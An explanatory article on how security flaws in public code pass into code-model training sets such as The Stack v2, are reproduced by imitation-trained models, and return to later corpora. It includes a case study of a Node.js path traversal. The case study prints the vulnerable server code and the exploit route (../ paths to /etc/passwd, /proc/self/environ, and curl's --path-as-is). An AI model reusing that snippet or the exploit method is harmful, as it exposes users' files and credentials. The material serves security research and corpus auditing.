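# How Flaws in Human Demonstrations Pass Through Imitation-Trained Models and Back Into Training Data

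## How models learn from human-written code

Language models learn to write code from code that people have written. Developers gather a very large corpus of text and code and train the model to predict what the authors wrote next. This is called imitation training, and it does not reward the model for writing correct code. The corpus includes the authors' mistakes, some of which are security holes, so a model can reproduce a flaw that a person wrote first. If someone then publishes code that the model wrote, the developers of a later model may collect the flaw again.

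Imitation training has the same effect on prose, but the effect is easier to study in code. Researchers can trace copies of a file from project to project, find the date someone fixed it, and attack a program to check whether a suspected vulnerability is real.

### Flaws, repositories and forks

A bug is a mistake that makes a program behave differently than its author intended. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, for instance to read private data. Two public catalogues cover such flaws. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists types of weakness, and CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) lists individual cases in particular software, such as CVE-2014-0160, the "Heartbleed" flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL.

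Suppose a website looks up a user by the name that a visitor types into a form. The programmer can paste the name into the database query, or can put a question mark in the query as a placeholder and pass the name separately. Both versions work in ordinary use, but the pasted version lets a visitor change what the query does by typing SQL code instead of a name. This flaw is called SQL injection and is number 89 in the CWE list.

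Programmers keep a project's files and the history of changes to them in a repository, often on the website GitHub. Each recorded change is a commit, which has a date, an author and usually a short message such as "fix injection in login". A fork is a copy of a repository that someone else can develop separately. When developers fix a flaw in the original, the fork keeps the old code until somebody copies the fix over.

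### Predicting the next token

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far (the context), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

loss = average over the corpus of −log p(actual next token | context)

The loss at one position is small if the model gave a high probability to the token the author wrote, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The loss does not measure whether the program works.

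Take the user lookup again, at the point where the author has typed `WHERE name = ` and must choose. Say that 30% of authors continue with the quotation mark that begins the pasted version, and 70% with the placeholder. If the model gives probability q to the quotation mark and 1 − q to the placeholder, its average loss here is

L(q) = −0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.3/q + 0.7/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.3. Using natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.61 at q = 0.3, 0.76 at q = 0.1, and 1.39 at q = 0.01. A model that almost always chose the safe version would therefore have a higher loss than one that reproduced the flaw at the human rate.

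The same reasoning covers any number of possible tokens. As Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, explains, a model free to represent any function would minimise the loss by reproducing the corpus frequencies:

p(token | context) = (times the token follows the context) ÷ (times the context occurs)

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) expresses this in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The cross-entropy loss equals the divergence between the data and the model plus a constant, so the same model minimizes both. The probability of a line of code is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the model matches the corpus on each of these probabilities, it also matches the corpus on the whole line. An ideal imitator that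 samples tokens in proportion to these probabilities will therefore write the flawed line 30% of the time.

This result is the same whether the 30% comes from three authors in ten who always paste the name in or from every author doing so three times in ten. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) treat the corpus as the work of several experts who each label the same inputs, and the function that minimises the loss is then the plain average of the experts' distributions. The model would separate careful authors from careless ones only if the context revealed the author's habits.

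Izzo tested how close real models come to the ideal by comparing the Pythia models, an openly documented family of up to 12 billion parameters, with exact counts from their training corpus. The comparison used total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions agree and 1 when they do not overlap. On 20% of a sample balanced by length and frequency, the distance was at most 0.0056. Many of the best matches were templates and code boilerplate with only one usual continuation, but a model can also match the corpus closely when more than one continuation is common. One fragment of markup occurs 5.4 million times, and what follows it is about as uncertain as a 78/22 split between two tokens. The largest model matched its frequencies to within about 0.01.

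The fit was poor elsewhere. The models did not memorise the continuations of many contexts that occur once or twice. Surprisingly, among contexts with at least 10,000 occurrences, the match got worse as the continuations became more varied. The opening of a Java text field, which occurs 14,151 times and can be followed by many different names, had a distance of 0.79. Pythia is small by current standards, and Izzo warns that larger models may differ. The 30% is best read as the value that training pushes towards, and the model's value for any particular context may differ noticeably from it.

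### Demonstrations that nobody checked

Researchers who train machines by imitation call the recorded examples demonstrations. In robotics, a laboratory might choose a skilled operator, record the task many times and keep only the successful attempts. In a code corpus, a demonstration is code that a person wrote and published. Its author may have been an expert or a beginner, and may have abandoned the program before it ran.

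A model that faithfully imitates such material also reproduces its errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) list "garbage in, garbage out" among the causes of model error, but they don't analyze it formally because they consider it self-evident. Their theorems concern errors that arise even when the training data contains none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a model that has had only imitation training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern that would let the model infer them. A flaw in generated code therefore need not have been copied from human code, and showing that it was requires evidence about the training data as well as the output.

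### The base rate depends on the context

The 30% in the example is a base rate, meaning the share of flawed examples among all the corpus examples that fit a given task or context. It can differ greatly from the share of flawed files in the whole corpus. In a corpus of one million files, for instance, 10,000 might look up a user by name, 3,000 of them unsafely. If the files contain no other flaws, the flaw rate of the corpus is 0.3%, but the base rate for this task is 30%. Adding another million files that have no flaws and never touch a database would halve the corpus rate without changing the base rate. Because the model's probabilities are conditional on the context, the base rate matters more to a programmer who asks for a user lookup than the corpus rate does.

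The base rate counts examples, so it equals "30% of authors" only if each author contributes equally. A snippet that a thousand people pasted into their projects counts a thousand times unless someone removes the copies. Also, most requests to a model match no passage in the corpus word for word, so the relevant base rate is that of similar contexts, and a researcher has to decide what counts as similar. The researcher could include all lookups by name, only those in the same programming language, or only those in the style of a beginner's tutorial. These choices can give different rates from the same corpus.

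### Temperature and post-training

The 30% result also assumes that the model's probabilities go unaltered when it picks a token. Most systems have a setting, the temperature T, that changes them. The program divides the logarithm of each probability by T and rescales the results so that they again add up to 1:

new p(x) = exp(log p(x) / T) ÷ Σ exp(log p(y) / T), with the sum over all tokens y

At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. Lower values shift probability towards the most likely token, and as T approaches zero the model picks that token every time. The effect is easy to calculate for two options that differ at a single token, as in the lookup.

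| Temperature | Flaw rate when 30% of examples are flawed | Flaw rate when 70% of examples are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 1.4% | 98.6% |

Sampling at a low temperature nearly eliminates mistakes that only a minority of programmers make, but it makes mistakes that most of them make nearly certain. So whether most programmers got something right can matter more than exactly how many did. Sampling at T = 1 doesn't suppress minority mistakes this way, and under the idealised conditions of Zhang and colleagues, the average of several experts never scores above the best of them.

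Most people use models that developers have put through post-training after imitation training. Post-training uses chosen examples, human preferences or rewards, such as a reward for code that passes its tests. Training on chosen examples usually keeps the cross-entropy loss and changes only the examples the model imitates. Reinforcement learning has a different objective. It adjusts the model towards outputs that earn a higher reward, and may not preserve the link to corpus frequencies.

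The evidence on this point concerns calibration, meaning that answers to which a model gives 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect rough calibration after imitation training. If a model's probabilities for its likelier outputs were too high or too low as a group, rescaling them would reduce the loss, so a model that has reached a minimum has little of this error left. They reprint OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) likewise predicts calibration only for models trained with cross-entropy, though its theory does not rule it out for others. How often something appears in the corpus is therefore a fair first guess at how often a model fresh from imitation training will produce it. It is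 a weaker guide to a finished product, whose output has to be measured.

### Building The Stack v2

Most companies do not disclose their training data, but The Stack v2 is public, and much of the research on flaws in training code relies on it. BigCode, an open collaboration led by ServiceNow and Hugging Face, built the dataset to train the StarCoder2 models. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

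They started with the 6 September 2023 version of the archive kept by Software Heritage, a non-profit organisation that periodically copies public source code. From each GitHub repository they took only the latest commit on the main branch. If a project had fixed a flaw before the archive last visited, they collected the fixed file, but they also collected forks and pasted copies that still had the flaw.

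They kept files with permissive licences or no licence. They then filtered out poor material, such as files with more than 100,000 lines, very long lines, few alphabetic characters, or a note saying a program had generated them. Fifteen volunteers also looked through about 1,000 file types and excluded 130.

The next step removed near-duplicates. The software grouped files that shared about 70% or more of their short token sequences and kept one file from each group. It preferred files from repositories with more stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity) and more forks, and used the latest commit date as a tiebreaker. A security repair often changes only a line or two, so the flawed and repaired versions of a long file can easily fall into the same group, where the version from the more popular repository is kept.

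A malware scan removed 59,442 files out of 654 million. It looked for programs written to do harm, not programs with unintentional security flaws. Another 22,066 files were removed at the request of developers who did not want their code in the corpus.

Lozhkov and colleagues list no filters that compiled ordinary source code, ran its tests or searched it for vulnerabilities. Some smaller additions had been checked more closely. One set of translated functions had passed unit tests, and the team kept only pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project) that the project had approved or merged. They also added 11 million questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, with the answers and their votes. The largest StarCoder2 model trained on the resulting 913 billion tokens about four and a half times, so a flawed file that passed the filters could affect training more than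 once.

Hugging Face released a successor, *The Stack v3*, in 2026. The full corpus covers 224 million repositories, and a filtered version for training holds about 4.9 trillion tokens. This time the team downloaded the code directly from GitHub, finishing on 7 August 2025, and included forks only if they had at least five stars. Hugging Face describes the quality filters as those of StarCoder2 with minor adjustments. They are still based on how a file looks, not on whether it works. The sample entries on display include a practice navigation bar and a weekend project from a training course, both with zero stars.

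### The route of a flaw

A flaw can start spreading well before anyone trains a model, when one programmer copies another's code. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, describe this as a kind of supply chain in which nobody upstream maintains the copied code, so each project that copies it has to find and fix the flaw itself. A crawler then gathers the copies, filters discard some of them, and the rest set the flaw's base rate in the training data. Jahanshahi and Mockus's audit of The Stack v2 found known vulnerabilities that had passed through collection and filtering.

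In training, a model learns to produce a flaw roughly as often as the flaw appears in its training code, though post-training may shift that probability. Whether the model reproduces the flaw for a programmer also depends on the request, the surrounding files and the temperature. Jahanshahi and Mockus regard generated code as its own supply chain, similar to copying except that it obscures where the code came from. They assumed that flaws in the corpus affect what a model writes, but acknowledged that direct evidence was lacking.

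The programmer may fix the flaw, or may publish the flawed code in a public repository, where the next crawler can find it. DeepLearning.AI's *Fresh Data for Coding Models* (2026) points out that a 2025 crawl of GitHub already takes in substantial amounts of code that AI models wrote or helped to write, so models trained on The Stack v3 learn partly from the output of earlier imitation-trained models.

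## One vulnerable snippet followed from 2010 into chatbots

*Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues, 2025) traces one flaw along most of this route, from a snippet a programmer posted in 2010 to code that chatbots wrote more than a decade later. The flaw is a path traversal (CWE-22), which lets a visitor to a website read files outside the folder the site's owner meant to publish. The team first noticed it in two prominent projects, obtained a CVE number for each, and then set out to learn how many other projects had it.

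### How the server leaks files

The snippet is a small web server for Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. It is supposed to send visitors files from the folder in which the programmer started it. With the error handling removed and some names changed, it looks like this:

```
http.createServer(function (request, response) {
  const asked = url.parse(request.url).pathname;
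  const file = path.join(process.cwd(), asked);
  fs.readFile(file, function (error, content) {
    response.end(content);
  });
}).listen(8888);
```

The first line creates the server and begins the function that handles each request. The second extracts the path from the requested address, so a request for `http://example.org/photos/cat.jpg` gives `/photos/cat.jpg`. The third builds the file's location on disk. `process.cwd()` is the folder the program is running in, say `/home/myapp`, and `path.join` attaches the visitor's path to it, which gives `/home/myapp/photos/cat.jpg`. The next two lines read the file and send it, and the last line sets the port the server listens on.

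The flaw is in the third line. In a file path, `..` means "go up one folder". According to the Node.js documentation, `path.join` joins the pieces and then normalizes the result, which includes resolving every `..`. If a visitor asks for `/../../etc/passwd`, the joined path is `/home/myapp/../../etc/passwd`. Going up twice from `myapp` leads to the root of the disk, so the result is `/etc/passwd`, the list of user accounts on a Unix-like system. Nothing after that line checks that the file is still inside `/home/myapp`. The attacker doesn't need to know how deep the folder is, because any extra `../` has no effect once the path reaches the root.

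The server will send any file it has permission to read. One of these, `/proc/self/environ`, holds the program's environment variables, where programmers often keep database passwords. Some versions of the server also load the whole file into memory before sending it. An attacker can crash these by requesting `/dev/urandom`, which supplies random bytes endlessly and can use up all the memory.

### Why developers missed it

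A developer who suspects this problem will probably test for it by typing an address containing `../` into a browser. The server appears safe because the browser removes the `../` before sending the request.

The standard for web addresses tells programs to resolve `..` segments before sending a request, and curl, a widely used command-line tool for sending web requests, does so. In *curl ootw*, curl's lead developer gives the example of a user entering `https://example.org/hello/../to/../your/../file`, for which curl asks the server for `/file`. Similarly, a test with `/../../etc/passwd` reaches the file server as `/etc/passwd`. The server looks for `/home/myapp/etc/passwd`, finds nothing, and returns an error that looks like a successful defence. Encoding the dots as `%2e%2e` doesn't help in a browser, because all browsers treat the two forms alike, while curl resolves only the plain one,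 as Gu (2021) pointed out in a discussion of the URL standard.

After security researchers objected to the clean-up, curl's developers added an option, `--path-as-is`, that sends the address unchanged. Attackers can use that option or write their own requests, so the clean-up doesn't stop them. Akhoundali and colleagues think the clean-up is the main reason the misunderstanding lasted so long.

### Fifteen years of copies and warnings

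The oldest copy the team found is ryanflorence's *Node.JS static file web server*, posted in 2010 as a Gist, GitHub's format for sharing short pieces of code. It gathered 543 stars and 204 forks, which is unusual for a Gist. In 2012 a commenter wrote that the code was vulnerable. Another raised the same concern in 2014, and someone else tested the code and declared it safe. In June 2018 a commenter explained the attack and gave a path that would fetch the system's password file. In March 2020 someone replied that the commenter evidently did not know how `path.join` works, because it would never leave the working directory. Akhoundali later joined the thread and posted a curl command with `--path-as-is`, along with a one-line program that prints what `path.join` returns.

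At least seven comments in the thread are about a different fault. Node.js had renamed a function that the snippet used, so the server no longer ran on newer versions. In June 2016 a commenter posted a corrected copy with the message "Fixed the whole code" but left the vulnerable line unchanged. Anyone who ran the old snippet on a newer version would notice the renamed function, but the path traversal caused no error in ordinary use. Popular code may therefore have fewer faults that stop it from working without having fewer security holes, which is a reason to be careful about treating stars as a sign of quality when choosing training data.

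The pattern also appeared in a community-written document on Mozilla's site for web developers in 2015 and stayed there until it was fixed in 2022. In late 2015, somebody copied the vulnerable version to Stack Overflow. That answer was updated several times but still had the flaw when Akhoundali and colleagues wrote their paper, and its page had been viewed more than 758,000 times. On another Stack Overflow page, with over 88,000 views, a developer suspected the flaw in 2016 but could not demonstrate it, and the code passed as safe.

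Several Node.js courses also taught the pattern, including a web development course at a leading US university. Earlier research had shown that developers copy vulnerable Stack Overflow snippets into their projects, and the dates here fit that account. The number of vulnerable files added per year rose until 2017 and again from 2019, around the release of a popular free course, though GitHub as a whole was also growing. Akhoundali and colleagues suggest the course as a possible cause but say they would need more evidence.

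The repaired Mozilla page still has a smaller hole. The code in MDN's *Node.js server without a framework* checks whether the final path begins with the path of the public folder, `static`, but does not require a slash after it. A request for `/../static-old/notes.txt` therefore passes the check if there is a neighbouring folder called `static-old`. Liran Tal demonstrated this kind of mistake in another Node.js file server, using folders called `public` and `public-isprivate`, and Miggo's *CVE 2023 26111* describes it in the package node-static. This hole exposes far less than the original flaw, but a model that imitates the page may reproduce the weak check, and anyone sorting training examples into flawed and fixed has to decide where such a page belongs.

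### Finding the vulnerable projects

GitHub's code search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so the team began with terms that almost any copy would contain, such as `http.createServer` and `path`, and then added words from the files they had downloaded to split the results into smaller groups. They ended up with 41,870 files from 40,546 projects.

Many of these files only happened to contain the right words. The team used Semgrep, a tool that analyses code without running it, to check whether a visitor's input could reach the part of the program that reads files. It flagged 8,397 files and passed 33,436.

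The team then tried to run each flagged program in a container, an isolated environment on their own machine. They put a file of random characters at the root of the container, outside the server's folder, and requested it with a series of `../` paths. The attack worked if the server returned those characters. Of the flagged files, 3,908 would not start automatically, 2,733 ran without returning the file, and 1,756 returned it. All but seven of those 1,756 returned it in response to plain `../` sequences, with no encoding or other tricks, and the endless file could also crash 484 of them.

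Akhoundali and colleagues describe these as 1,756 vulnerable projects, but 36 repositories contained two vulnerable files each, so there are closer to 1,720 separate repositories. The true number on GitHub is certainly higher. The team manually started the 30 most popular programs that had failed to run, and nine were vulnerable. They also did not look for the flaw in forks, and the most popular affected project has more than 5,200 forks.

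None of this shows what share of Node.js file servers have the flaw. Calculating that would also require a count of the servers that handle paths safely, and the team did not separate those from the other kinds of program among the files that Semgrep passed.

### The repair record

Because each copy had its own variable names and style, the team used GPT-4 to write the repairs. When they first asked chatbots to fix the path traversal, the answers changed unrelated code and sometimes introduced new vulnerabilities. So they designed the repair themselves and had GPT-4 fit it into each program. The repair rejects any request whose path contains two dots in a row, and most patches added five lines. The software checked that the patched program still answered an ordinary request and that the attacks now failed. If a patch did not pass, the software retried up to 20 times. The team ended up with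 1,600 working patches.

Universiteit Leiden's *Vulnerability in open-source code has been floating around for 15 years* (2025) reports that around 1,600 projects "have already been patched", but that figure counts patches that worked on the team's own machine. Maintainers fixed the public code in 63 projects.

The team had sent full details to 464 projects, and 14% of them fixed the flaw. Popular projects fixed it more often. Thirteen of the 31 that received a private report did so, compared with 50 of the 433 that received a pull request. Some maintainers answered that they used the server only for development or testing, and two mistook the report for spam. The team did not contact most of the small or abandoned projects, so fewer than 4% of the vulnerable files it had found were repaired.

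They presented the paper in August 2025, the same month Hugging Face finished downloading the code for The Stack v3. Most copies of the snippet that entered that corpus probably still had the flaw.

### The chatbot test

Akhoundali and colleagues also asked chatbots to write the server. They used eight chatbot settings, counting each mode of Microsoft's Copilot separately, and repeated each request ten times. In one series, they asked for a static file server without third-party libraries, then asked the chatbot in the same conversation to make it secure. In the other, they asked for a secure server from the start. They attacked every program the chatbots wrote.

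| Request | Vulnerable programs, all settings | Leaving out GPT-3.5 and Copilot "balanced" |
|---|---|---|
| File server, no mention of security | 76 of 80 (95%) | 56 of 60 (93%) |
| Follow-up request to make it secure | 42 of 80 (52.5%) | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Secure file server from the start | 56 of 80 (70%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |

The table includes the right-hand column because GPT-3.5 and Copilot's balanced mode never wrote a safe server, whatever the request. Those two account for almost half of the failures after the follow-up. The 80 programs are ten repetitions from each of eight settings, and at least three of those settings belong to one product. A different selection of chatbots could therefore have given quite different percentages.

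Most of the settings could evidently produce a safe server sometimes, but rarely did unless the user brought up security. It is less clear why asking afterwards worked better than asking at the start. The follow-up gives the model a finished program to examine and a second attempt, but the team did not test either explanation. In Copilot's creative mode, asking at the start worked better.

### A learned copy or a fresh mistake

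Akhoundali and colleagues conclude that the chatbots "have learned the vulnerable code pattern", which Akhoundali described to Universiteit Leiden as "garbage in, garbage out". They may well be right, because the pattern had been public for over a decade on the kind of pages that models train on, and hundreds of thousands of programmers had read them. But the team did not inspect any chatbot's training data, and the results would look much the same if the models had produced the flaw independently.

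Joining the folder to the requested path is the most obvious way to write this server. A programmer who had never seen the Gist could easily write the same line, and some of the people behind the 1,756 files may have done so. A model that had learned from safe programs how to join paths in Node.js could also write it. The request made this more likely by ruling out ready-made packages, some of which check the path automatically.

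The 95% figure is inconclusive because nobody knows the base rate, and the temperature setting and post-training could both have moved the chatbots' output away from that rate.

The Gist has some distinctive features, such as the wording of its start-up message, and a chatbot that reproduced them would probably be drawing on a copy. Such resemblance would be better evidence, but Akhoundali and colleagues report how many attacks succeeded, not how closely the programs matched the original. A more direct approach is to compare models trained with and without the flawed code, as other researchers have done with other flaws. Even if the chatbots did learn the pattern from copies, the team could not say whether GitHub projects or tutorials had more influence, which a developer cleaning a corpus would need to know.

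The rates also come from GPT-3.5, which is several generations behind the models of late 2026. The one later case in this material is an informal account on the website Node.js Security, which describes GPT-4o, also now out of date, failing to repair a path traversal in a deliberately vulnerable application. Repeating the original test on a current model would be easy, since it takes one request to generate the server and one curl command to attack it.

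## Tracking copied code into training sets

Akhoundali and colleagues searched for a single flaw and could confirm each case with an attack. To count the flaws of all kinds in a training set, researchers have to recognise copied code among hundreds of millions of files, most of which nobody will ever run. Programmers call identical or nearly identical pieces of code clones. Several methods can find clones, but each misses some.

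### How to recognise a copy

The fastest way to find copied code is to compare hashes. Git, which keeps the history of most repositories, gives every version of a file a hash, a 40-character string that depends only on the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash even if their names differ, so a researcher can look for copies without opening any files. But changing a single character produces an entirely different hash, so this method misses every edited copy. It would have missed most of the path traversal servers, because programmers had chosen their own variable names.

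A shared hash doesn't prove that a file was copied. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) reports 690,500 changes in a 0.1% sample of public commits that added a file already present in another project. It attributes 28.9% of these to coincidence or to programs that generate the same file for every user.

Token-based tools can find edited copies. A tool of this kind splits code into tokens, ignores comments and spacing, and may replace every name with the same placeholder. The vulnerable line of the file server,

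```
const file = path.join(process.cwd(), asked);
```

then becomes something like

```
const NAME = NAME.NAME(NAME.NAME(), NAME);
```

and so does a copy that calls its variables `target` and `uri`. Unfortunately, so does any other line with the same shape, including harmless ones that have nothing to do with files. Tools that accept near matches can also group a flawed file with its repaired version, as the duplicate filter for The Stack v2 could. Reid, Eng and colleagues (2021), in *Tracing Vulnerable Code Lineage*, describe a flaw in the emulator QEMU that its developers fixed by changing one type from `int` to `size_t`. Exact hashes separate two such files. They also work at a much larger scale, since token comparison becomes impractical with billions of files.

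Neither method shows which of two versions came first, or whether one repairs the other. Commit histories contain that information, but each repository normally holds only its own history. World of Code, a research archive that Mockus helped to build, combines these histories. Its 2021 edition covered more than 173 million repositories. Researchers can look up any version of a file to find every project that has contained it and the versions that came directly before and after it in each.

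Suppose a programmer copied a file in 2015 and never changed it, and the original project fixed a flaw in that file in 2017. A researcher can look up the copy's hash in the original project and find the fix, even if the programmer didn't record the source. The search fails if the programmer edited the file before first committing it, because the archive then has no unedited copy to match. It also fails for a snippet pasted into a larger file.

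### Snippets from Stack Overflow

Researchers who study pasted snippets mostly start from Stack Overflow, which dates every answer and keeps every edit. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) looked for the site's code in 1.3 million Android apps. They collected 4,019 snippets that called a security library, for example to encrypt data or to check a website's certificate. Reviewers labelled some by hand, and a classifier trained on those labels sorted the rest. It marked 1,161 as insecure. Typical faults were an encryption key written into the program and a certificate check that accepted any certificate. The team found the snippets inside apps by comparing graphs of how the steps of a program depend on one another.

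Security-related snippets matching code on Stack Overflow appeared in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps, or about 197,000, had at least one insecure snippet. An app with nine safe snippets and one unsafe one would count, so the share of snippets that were insecure could be lower than 97.9%. A match also doesn't establish where the developer got the code, because the developer and the person who answered on Stack Overflow may both have taken it from the same tutorial.

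Some programmers leave a link to the answer they copied code from. Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, used these links to trace C++ code. They started with 1,325 answers that GitHub files linked to, merged identical snippets, and reviewed the remaining 2,056 snippets by hand. In 868 hours of review, they found 99 vulnerable snippets in 69 answers. Agreement among the three main reviewers was only 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so a larger group discussed the cases and voted. The most common label, "bad coding practices", covers weaknesses that are not exploitable by themselves.

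Verdi and colleagues write that 2,859 GitHub projects reused the vulnerable snippets, but this is the number of files that link to one of the 69 answers, and a file can link to an answer without containing its flawed code. Of 1,539 files linked to code with an infinite loop, only four appeared to contain the loop. When the team searched all the linked files for distinctive pieces of the flawed code, they found 287 that probably had the flaw, a tenth of the total. Developers had fixed it in 34 of these. There may be many more copies without a link, since most people who copy from Stack Overflow don't leave one.

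In *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution on Open-Source Software Security*, Jallow, Schilling and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after an answer changed, matching the code itself rather than relying on links. They searched 11,479 popular GitHub projects for every version of 1.5 million snippets that were at least ten lines long and had been edited at least once. For Java and C, they accepted matches more than 83% similar. For Python and JavaScript, their tool could find only exact copies. The search took about 17 weeks on four large servers.

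When several answers matched the same piece of code, the researchers picked the most likely source based on date, similarity and popularity. In a test on 315 pieces of code whose authors had named a source, this procedure chose the correct source 304 times.

They found 4,755 snippet versions in the projects. Stack Overflow had a newer version of 2,405 of them, and 2,109 projects contained at least one outdated copy. They found no case in which a project had updated its copy to match a later edit. Most of the edits had nothing to do with security. After checking by hand, they identified 26 posts whose fixes for bugs or vulnerabilities were missing from 43 projects.

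One of those projects was the search engine Apache Lucene-Solr, where a developer had added the snippet in January 2012. Years later, a commenter on Stack Overflow pointed out that attackers could use it to read confidential data, and someone corrected the answer in March 2021, but the project still had the old version. In 12 of the 29 incidents for which the team could reconstruct the dates, however, the warning was already on the page when the developer added the code, and had been there for 495 days on average. When Jallow and colleagues reported the problems, 33 of the 43 projects fixed them, which suggests that most maintainers hadn't known about them. These were popular, maintained projects, so the response was probably much better than it would be across GitHub as a whole.

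### Orphan vulnerabilities

Programmers also copy entire files and libraries. *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software* (Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2022) uses the term "orphan vulnerability" for a security flaw that survives in copied code after someone has fixed it in another project. He and colleagues describe one that lasted nearly nine years in PointCloudLibrary, whose developers had copied code from the compression library zlib and did not apply zlib's later fix.

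Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus wrote a program that starts from the commit that fixed a flaw. It uses World of Code to list the file's earlier versions, which it presumes vulnerable, and the later versions, which it presumes safe. It then finds every project that ever contained a vulnerable version and checks which version the project has now. These are the results for three flaws in 2021:

| Flaw | Date of original fix | Projects still vulnerable | Projects with the fix | File changed, status unknown |
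|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, in OpenSSL | April 2014 | 121 | 3,156 | 211 |
| CVE-2017-12652, in the image library libpng | August 2017 | 63,441 | 458 | 20,274 |
| CVE-2021-3449, in OpenSSL | March 2021 | 1,614 | 11 | 1,079 |

Heartbleed got much more news coverage than the libpng flaw, which may explain much of the difference. Many of the projects in the table are forks. When the team merged related repositories, the 1,614 projects in the last row fell to 132. The table also leaves out projects that first copied a file after the fix, so it can't show what share of all copies are flawed.

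For the libpng count, the team assumed that all 951 earlier versions of the file had the flaw. They checked 88 active, independent projects by hand and found the flaw in 82. The other six had repaired or removed the file since the archive's last update. GitHub's Dependabot, which warns developers about vulnerable packages, had not flagged libpng in any of the projects. It reads the list of packages that a project declares, which doesn't include copied files. The team sent a patch to all 82 projects. Within two weeks, seven had accepted it, one had updated libpng, and two had declined. The rest did not reply.

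Reid, Rahkema and Walden (2023) extended the search to 3,615 flaws. Other projects had copied 3,014 of the vulnerable files, producing about 3.04 million copies in some 719,000 projects. The copy never changed in 94.4% of cases, and the project replaced it with the repaired file in only 3.3%. Most of the projects were small, and 71% had a single author. But even in popular projects, with at least 100 stars, half of the repairs took more than three years.

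He and colleagues report much higher repair rates. They followed 17,314 commits that had copied a file with a known vulnerability and found that between 47% and 84% led to a repair. The lower figure counts projects that adopted the exact fixed file, and the higher one counts any that changed the vulnerable version. The two studies probably differ because He and colleagues searched for the last version before each fix, while Reid, Rahkema and Walden also included all the older versions. A project with the last version is likely to be following the original closely. Even in the more favourable study, the median repair took 640 days, and a crawler that visits during that time will collect the flawed file.

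Copies can also be out of date from the start. In He and colleagues' larger sample, the material was typically 155 days old when someone copied it, and more than a year old in 38.5% of cases. A programmer can therefore copy a flaw long after it was fixed in the original. Only 4.3% of copies came with a usable record of their source, so most later maintainers would not know where to look for a fix.

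### The audit of The Stack v2

The Stack v2 lists the hash of each file it contains, so Jahanshahi and Mockus could compare it directly with World of Code. They examined the full set and the most heavily cleaned version, which covers 17 programming languages. For each file, they checked whether any public project had later changed it. They counted a change as a bug fix if its message contained a word such as "fix", "bug", "error" or "patch", and as a fix for a known vulnerability if the message contained a CVE number.

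| | Full set | Cleaned set |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct files | 582.9 million | 87.2 million |
| Files with a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Share of those changed by a bug fix | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| All files with a known later fix | about 3% (17 million) | about 1.5% (1.3 million) |

The last row is the product of the two above it: 0.173 × 0.173 ≈ 0.030 for the full set and 0.102 × 0.144 ≈ 0.015 for the cleaned one. Both products are estimates because Jahanshahi and Mockus took the first percentage from a random sample of files and the second from a random sample of commits, which is more likely to include files that many projects have changed.

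The audit searched the whole cleaned set for known vulnerabilities and found 19,944 files, about one in 4,400, whose later versions fix a total of 6,947 CVEs. This roughly matches the estimate from the sample. There, 1.9% of the bug-fixed files had a CVE fix, which would imply about 24,000 such files in the cleaned set. The fixes weren't especially new, since half of all the updates the audit found dated from June 2020 or earlier, more than three years before the snapshot BigCode used.

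The cleaned set does better on both percentages, but it's hard to say how much of the difference is due to the filters. Every file in the cleaned set should also be in the full set, yet Jahanshahi and Mockus found that the two lists overlapped by only 26%. They don't explain why. The cleaned set also covers far fewer languages, which could change the percentages by itself.

Probably far more than 3% of the files have flaws. About 58% of the files in the full set were never changed by any public project after they were created, so the audit has no fix to find if one of them has a bug. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that people rarely used most of these files. The audit also misses flaws that nobody has noticed, fixes whose messages use words it doesn't search for, and edited copies that no longer match a known version. It would count most copies of the path traversal server as sound because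 their owners never repaired them.

Some errors also inflate the shares. Jahanshahi and Mockus checked 20 of the supposed bug fixes and found three that were not clearly fixes. If 15% of the total were wrong in the same way, the shares would fall to about 2.5% and 1.2%, though a sample of 20 is too small to establish the error rate. A genuine fix may also change several files when only one had the bug. Loose keywords affect the CVE count less, because a message that gives a CVE number refers to a particular vulnerability.

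The project named in the dataset may hold a copy of the file that never received the fix. About 15% of the files in the full set appear in more than one project, and in 67% of those cases, The Stack v2 named a different project from the one where the file first appeared.

The 3% is the rate across the whole corpus, not the rate for any particular task, and the audit did not measure its effect on model output.

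### How copying multiplies a mistake

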